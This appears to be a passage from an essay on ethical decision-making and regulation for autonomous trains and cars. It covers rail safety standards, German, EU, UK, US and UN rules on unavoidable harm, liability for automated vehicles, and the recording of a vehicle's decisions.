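Unlike the bystander in a trolley case, the dispatchers had more than 20 minutes but were wrong about important facts. They thought the passenger train was about two miles beyond Commerce, when it was about 13 miles away. The cars covered 28 miles in about 24 minutes, an average of 70 mph. Software that timed them between signals could have shown early on that they were not slowing down, and could also have shown where the passenger train was. With better information, the dispatchers might have found a safer option before anyone had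 to weigh the residents' safety against the passengers'.

Union Pacific responded by installing derails, which push runaway vehicles off the track, at storage sidings with a gradient of 0.5% or more. It also gave dispatchers gradient charts and written procedures for runaways, which include promptly notifying local emergency services. A derail at Montclair would probably have stopped the cars near the yard at low speed. Somebody would still have decided where a runaway should crash, but they would have done so in advance, with time to find a place away from houses.

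### Closed metros and open lines

Most unattended passenger trains run on metros with fences, tunnels or platform doors to keep people off the track. UITP counted more than 1,350 km of fully automated metro in 48 cities at the end of 2020, about 8% of all metro infrastructure. The United States has been slower to automate. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Honolulu already has a fully automated line, while Washington and Los Angeles have plans that will take years to carry out.

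Open lines have level crossings, trespassers, fallen trees and platforms without doors. Copenhagen's suburban S-Bane is due to become fully automated. According to DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler's *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (2026), the Danish state railway has ordered 226 trains for what the companies call the world's largest fully automated open railway system. Passenger service is planned to start in 2032 (Megaproject, 2026).

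Trials on conventional railways have been much more modest. In September 2026, Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* announced that a German project had shown fully automated driving to be feasible on open railways. According to the project's handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the train drove itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. It could respond to an obstacle by sounding its horn, braking or informing the control centre. On the public network in Stuttgart, the project tested only the obstacle detection, which ran in shadow mode, without controlling the train.

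A train braking at 1 m/s² from 40 km/h stops in about 62 m, so the trial is good evidence for moving empty trains around depots but weak evidence for running at 160 km/h. Other tests had similar limits. *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) mentions a Dutch trial in 2023 in which a train without passengers drove itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station. A newer project led by Siemens combines obstacle detection with a human who can drive a high-speed train remotely in the depot.

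Siemens also says that its train automatically switches to a safe state after any malfunction. For a train in a depot, that can mean stopping, but engineers would first have to decide which state is safe for a train in a burning tunnel.

### Why rail standards keep AI out of critical functions

Railways assign each safety function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how rarely it must fail. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a SIL 4 function must have fewer than ten dangerous failures in a billion hours, or less than one in about 11,000 years of continuous operation. On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend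 on it. They note that developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in AI models, far below what these levels require.

The two figures measure different things, errors per image and failures per hour. The more basic difficulty is proving that a learned system is safe. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), from the French rail safety authority, explains that engineers can show a conventional program is safe by checking that its rules are complete and correctly coded. A machine-learning model's results also depend on values learned from data, so correct code is not enough. CLEARSY (2026), a company that develops railway safety software, contrasts the "black box" of machine learning with the "white box" that safety work requires. It suggests having the model produce results that a separate safety controller can verify, an arrangement similar to an ethical governor.

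Safety standards discourage AI in critical functions, though less strongly than is sometimes reported. According to Milburn and Erskine (2019), IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, lists AI as "positively not recommended" above safety integrity level (SIL) 1. For railway software, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that EN 50128 accepted AI only at SIL 0, the level below the safety levels. EN 50716 has since replaced EN 50128 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023).

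A draft amendment to EN 50716 from April 2026 adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. As BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications* explains, there are no mature standards yet for checking AI in critical functions, so the committee did not relax the existing provisions. The draft, published in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

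- making sure the training data are complete and accurate enough;
- checking trained software whose structure nobody can analyse;
- confirming that it has learned the intended function;
- dealing with its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its lack of causal understanding.

European law normally requires a function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. EPSF describes a possible way around this target, since an applicant may use a less demanding one if it maintains the existing level of safety. Human drivers misread signals far more often than once in a billion hours, so matching them is easier than meeting the normal target.

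### Certifying an autonomous train

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska propose using UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for self-driving cars. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough in its operational design domain. They designed a train controller on paper and assessed it as a thought experiment.

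Their design uses AI in the critical functions only for perception, such as detecting obstacles and reading signals. A conventional program with fixed responses decides what to do, and engineers can certify it under the existing railway standards. The train slows down if its position is uncertain. If it loses an essential function, a person drives it remotely or goes to the train.

Each perception function has two channels that work differently, such as a camera and a radar. Suppose each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million times. If the train meets one obstacle every 1,000 hours, that means one dangerous miss in a billion hours, which would satisfy SIL 4. But if fog makes both channels miss together once in 10,000 obstacles, the rate is about 100 times higher. The safety case therefore depends heavily on showing that the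 channels fail for different reasons.

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams could be certified in this way, but not high-speed trains, because obstacle detection has only worked reliably at speeds up to 120 km/h. Even at that speed, a train braking at 1 m/s² has to detect an obstacle more than 550 m away. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), notes that the detector must also determine whether the obstacle is on the train's own track.

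The proposal leaves little room for explicit ethical agents. Haxthausen and colleagues think trains controlled by BDI agents, the kind of program Dennis and Fisher use, are the least likely to be certified, because the agents' beliefs and plans can change after approval. An agent with a fixed set of plans and formally verified choices would avoid part of this objection. Haxthausen and colleagues also acknowledge that autonomous trains take over ethical rules that railways used to leave to drivers, including when to break a rule to prevent an accident. Somebody has to check those exceptions too, even if the train never reasons about them.

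### How far the 2006 argument holds

The argument for moral reasoning on the spot is weak on a closed metro. It depends on engineers being unable to settle the important decisions in advance, but metro engineers have removed most of the situations that would require one, and braking deals with most of the rest. Open lines are somewhat less predictable but give a train few additional options, so a train that reasoned about a trespasser would almost always reach the same conclusion as one that followed a rule.

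The argument is stronger for tunnel fires and runaway trains, where stopping may be dangerous or impossible and protecting one group can endanger another. These decisions belong largely to controllers, who can see the whole network and often have minutes to act. Allen and colleagues expected most passengers to prefer human judgement in a crisis. A railway can provide it more easily than a driverless car can, because it already has controllers on duty. At Commerce, the controllers most needed a computer to give them the speed of the runaway cars and the position of the passenger train.

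## Who sets the standard, and who answers for the choice?

After the derailment at Commerce, investigators could interview the dispatchers who had chosen the side track. A driverless car has nobody on board who makes such a choice, so lawmakers have to decide beforehand how it should behave and who is responsible when it injures somebody. Germany has unusually detailed rules on unavoidable harm, but they still leave out much of what a car would need to resolve a dilemma.

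### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving, among them a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their 20 rules appeared in the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules call first for engineers to prevent dilemmas, for example by restricting where cars operate, improving sensors and brakes, and warning people at risk. For harm that is still unavoidable, they say:

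- human life comes first, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people;
- a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution;
- nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable";
- people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

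In Milford and colleagues' boulder case, the car can save its passenger only by swerving and killing somebody on the pavement. The last rule forbids this, because the passenger is taking part in traffic and the person on the pavement is not. The rule about offsetting is harder to apply when the car must hit either two motorcyclists or one. On one interpretation, a manufacturer may adopt a general policy of reducing injuries, because nobody knows in advance whom it will help, but nobody may trade one identified person for another. A car following that policy would still steer towards the one motorcyclist.

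The Ethics Commission also held that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, cannot be "clearly standardized" or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend too much on the particular situation and on how the people in it behave. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards and considers the special circumstances, and the Commission thought such judgements would be hard to turn into general instructions.

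Supporters of moral reasoning on the spot start from much the same premise as the Ethics Commission, but the Commission drew a different conclusion because it did not think software could replace a responsible driver's moral judgement. Prevention makes dilemmas rarer, but a Level 4 car that still faces one has no driver to decide.

### From ethical rules to legal requirements

The German Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 turned part of this into law. As Hölzer summarises it, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each and put human life first. If every option endangers somebody's life, it must not give people different weight based on personal characteristics.

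These requirements leave out the rules on offsetting victims and sacrificing bystanders. They therefore don't settle whether a car may consider how many people are at risk, or whether it may steer towards one person on the pavement to save two on the road.

EU law has a similar ban. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated driving systems. The system must not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside. It should also consider how vulnerable other road users are. A planner may therefore take into account that a cyclist is easier to injure than a motorist, but it may not value one's life above the other's.

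A car can obey the ban and still treat people unequally. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may include too few people from some groups. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 m/s in heavy rain and brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects somebody. It stops in time if it detects an adult 15 m ahead, but if it detects a child only 9 m ahead, it hits the child at 5 m/s, even though its program contains no rule about age. To find such differences, developers have to label children in their test data and compare the results. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much such unequal treatment is acceptable, since engineers can reduce it but probably not eliminate it.

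### Compared with which driver?

Under the EU regulation, an automated vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if its overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding comparison, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

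For example, suppose that human drivers average four crashes per million miles, but careful and competent drivers average only two. A driverless car that averages three would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one, so it could satisfy the EU definition and fall short of the British aim. The crash rate of careful and competent drivers would be hard to establish, because crash statistics do not separate them from other drivers.

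The British standard is easier to apply to conduct. An inspector can ask whether a careful and competent driver would have crossed the solid line to pass the stopped van, or slowed down for a small child waiting at the kerb, even if no rule mentions vans or children. The standard helps less in a true dilemma, because careful drivers have no settled practice for choosing whom to hit.

The United States plans a different kind of standard. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, announced work on "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. The plan followed the cars' failures around school buses, roadworks and emergency scenes. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

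A test for the blocked lane might require a car to pass a stationary van within a minute and leave a cyclist 1.5 m of room. Manufacturers would know what to do, and testers would all get the same answer. But a car could pass the test and still wait for a minute beside a burning van. A general standard can cover situations its drafters did not foresee, but a manufacturer may not find out what it requires until after a crash. The choice between a specific test and a general standard resembles the choice between fixed rules and moral reasoning.

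The United Nations chose a more general approach too. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must produce a safety case, as Haxthausen and colleagues propose for trains, and keep monitoring their vehicles in service. The rules rely more on these methods than on pass-or-fail tests, according to UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

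When a collision is unavoidable, the draft quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, requires only that the car "aim to mitigate" its severity. Suppose the car must hit either a minibus, bruising its six passengers, or a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. The requirement is ambiguous here because hitting the cyclist injures fewer people, but hitting the minibus causes less serious injuries. A manufacturer could argue for either choice in its safety case.

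The requirements were at very different stages in late 2026:

| | Requirement for unavoidable harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Reduce harm, put human life first, ignore personal characteristics | In force since 2021 |
| EU | Ignore personal characteristics; do not put people outside the car below those inside | In force since 2022, with limits on numbers |
| UK | No separate rule in the Act, only the general driver standard | Law since 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
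| US | No federal standard for driving behaviour yet | Early stage; final rules planned before the presidential term ends in January 2029 |
| UN | Aim to reduce the severity of the collision | Global regulation adopted; companion regulation awaiting the end of an objection period |

The EU allows at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle approved under its small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with self-parking cars. Starting with these cars avoids most of the hard cases because they move very slowly.

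The UN project has two parts because countries approve vehicles differently. The global regulation adopted in June belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to bring some or all of the text into national law. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not do so. The companion text, draft UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation 185 will take effect after a six-month period that began on 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

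In the United States, the first rules to advance concerned equipment. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes an October proposal on the specifications of vehicles that only a computer can drive. The proposal would not regulate how these vehicles treat cyclists.

### Defective product or careless driver?

Who pays after a crash may depend on what kind of agent the car is. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

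1. If an implicit ethical agent behaves badly, its design or the product has failed, so the product is defective.
2. An explicit ethical agent interprets open-ended duties for itself, so its manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will never do a particular thing.
3. The manufacturer can guarantee only that the agent will always take certain considerations into account.
4. A harmful choice does not therefore prove a defect, and a court has to ask whether the machine took due care.

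They illustrate step 1 with a toaster that electrocutes its owner. Nobody accuses the toaster of attempted murder, because it has simply malfunctioned.

Suppose two cars each hit a cyclist while passing a smoking van. The first had a fixed rule to leave cyclists 1.5 m but left only 0.7 m, so it was defective. The second had no fixed distance, so it estimated the risk to the cyclist and compared this with the danger of waiting beside the van. It left 1.2 m, but the cyclist fell towards it. If its estimate and comparison were reasonable, its driving may have met the standard of due care, and the second cyclist would have a weaker claim than the first despite being just as badly hurt.

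The argument also gives manufacturers an incentive not to verify their cars' behaviour. A car is an explicit agent under the outside definition only if nobody can guarantee its good behaviour. A company that proved its car would always leave 1.5 m would be liable for a defect whenever the car came closer, while one that proved nothing could ask the court to judge its car by the more forgiving standard of due care. Courts could limit this by treating inadequate verification as carelessness, but they would then be judging the company instead of the car.

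Product liability law in some places already resembles a due-care standard. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An injured cyclist could argue that the second car's manufacturer should have given the car a minimum distance to keep, even if it reasoned well with the design it had. So the move from defect to due care is less abrupt than Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest.

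Strict liability would avoid the question by making the manufacturer pay for the harm its cars cause, even if nobody was careless. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that this could discourage companies from developing explicit ethical agents, and that it gives them little reason to be transparent, since a court would not need to examine how the car decided.

The first objection is weak if strict liability applies to every car. Suppose a rule-based fleet injures 100 people a year and a reasoning fleet of the same size injures 80, at an average cost of €200,000 each. The reasoning fleet's manufacturer then pays €16 million a year instead of €20 million, so it has a reason to develop ethical reasoning as long as doing so costs less than €4 million a year. The objection is stronger if only explicit agents face strict liability, because a company could then escape it by going back to fixed rules.

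The objection about transparency is more convincing. If a cyclist receives compensation without having to prove anything, the cyclist and the regulator may never learn why the car came so close. But lawmakers can require records regardless of who pays.

Strict liability also makes the ban on using personal characteristics more important, because compensation for a death often depends on the victim's lost earnings. A car that minimised its manufacturer's costs might therefore steer towards a pensioner to avoid a surgeon. Making the company pay encourages it to reduce injuries, but does not ensure that it distributes the risk fairly.

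Current law mostly leaves responsibility with companies and insurers. The Ethics Commission wanted ordinary product liability to apply, and wanted manufacturers to be required to monitor and improve the systems they have sold. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated car to compensate the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases if a company withholds evidence. None of these laws requires a court to decide whether the car was an explicit ethical agent.

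### Who should choose the values?

A manufacturer knows best what its cars can detect and control, but it also has a commercial reason to favor its passengers, who can choose another brand if they feel unsafe. Cyclists don't have that influence because they can't choose which cars they meet.

The legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that the car's user should choose instead, using an "ethical knob". The knob would run from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. Suppose hitting a wall gives the passenger a 30% chance of dying, while driving on gives a pedestrian a 50% chance. On the impartial setting, the car hits the wall. It drives on only if the user has made the passenger's life count more than 1.67 times as much as the pedestrian's.

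The knob makes the user responsible for a choice that drivers have always faced, and the law sometimes excuses people who save their own lives at another's expense. A company that made the same choice for thousands of strangers could not rely on that excuse so easily. But someone who sets the knob to egoistic in advance has time to think, unlike a driver reacting to sudden danger.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller also objected that individual settings can leave everybody worse off. Suppose two owners each have an annual injury risk of 10 in a million if both cars are impartial and 12 in a million if both are egoistic. If only one car is egoistic, its owner's risk is 8 and the other owner's is 15. Each owner is safer with the egoistic setting, whatever the other does, so both choose it and each faces a risk of 12 instead of 10. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the same setting should be compulsory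 for everyone.

EU law already rules out the egoistic settings on the ethical knob, because a car may not give people outside it lower priority than those inside. The altruistic settings may still be lawful, but an owner who chose one would also be choosing it for any children in the back seat.

That leaves regulators and the public. Hölzer discusses a method that the philosophers Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair recommend for combining the two. A policy gains support the more it agrees with public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights are used to break ties. For example, the public is divided over whether cars should favour the young. Utilitarians might favour them because they have more years to live, while Kantians would forbid any such distinction. The right to equal treatment then breaks the tie, so the policy would not take age into account.

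The result depends heavily on the quality of the surveys. Paulo and Kirchmair cite one as finding that 81.6% of people wanted to save the greater number even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment. Hölzer also doubts that human rights can settle which policy to choose when several are compatible with them. They could rule out weighing people by age, but they would not determine how much extra risk to a cyclist would justify saving a minute.

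A regulator that used this method would at least have to publish its reasons, and voters could object. Local authorities also want a say. In September, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from NACTO, an association of American city transport officials, gave NHTSA recommendations on deploying driverless cars in urban areas. Regulators are best placed to make the moral choice and manufacturers the technical one, so regulators could set limits on risk and let manufacturers decide how to meet them.

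### Reconstructing a decision

Whoever sets the standard, an investigator has to find out whether a particular car met it. The car's record would need to include:

- what the car detected, and how certain it was;
- the options it considered, including those it rejected;
- the outcome it predicted for each option, and the risk to each person;
- the version of the software, with its rules, rankings and weights;
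- the rule or comparison that settled the choice;
- any messages to and from remote staff.

A video of a self-driving car passing a stopped school bus doesn't show why the car did so, but the car's records can. If they show that the car never recognised the bus, its perception was at fault. If it recognised the bus but ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped, its priorities were at fault. If a remote assistant told it that the bus was not loading children, as happened in Austin in January, the record of messages would show that.

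Storage should not be an obstacle. If a planner compares 500 options ten times a second and saves 20 four-byte numbers for each, it produces 24 megabytes of data a minute. A car could keep the last few minutes in memory and save them permanently after a crash, a near miss or an unusual manoeuvre.

A model that turns images directly into a path may have no list of options to save. Investigators would need its sensor data and exact software to rerun the decision. If the model starts from random numbers, as Alpamayo 1 does, they would also need those numbers, or the second run might produce a different path. They could then remove the cyclist from the images, as Manalu and colleagues did with other objects, to test whether the cyclist influenced the path, although this would not provide a moral reason for it.

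The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving. According to Sidley, it must record safety-related performance data, protect them against manipulation and make them available in standard formats. Sidley's description does not mention the options a car rejected or the weights behind its choice. Without a record of these, a court could establish what the car did but would struggle to apply the due care test of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, which depends on what the car took into account.

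Access to the records matters as much as what they contain. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation of its San Francisco crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The Ethics Commission had suggested an independent public agency to learn from accidents involving automated vehicles. Such an agency could compare records across companies, but it would still need some help from the manufacturer. The UN rules require manufacturers to supply the information needed to interpret the data.
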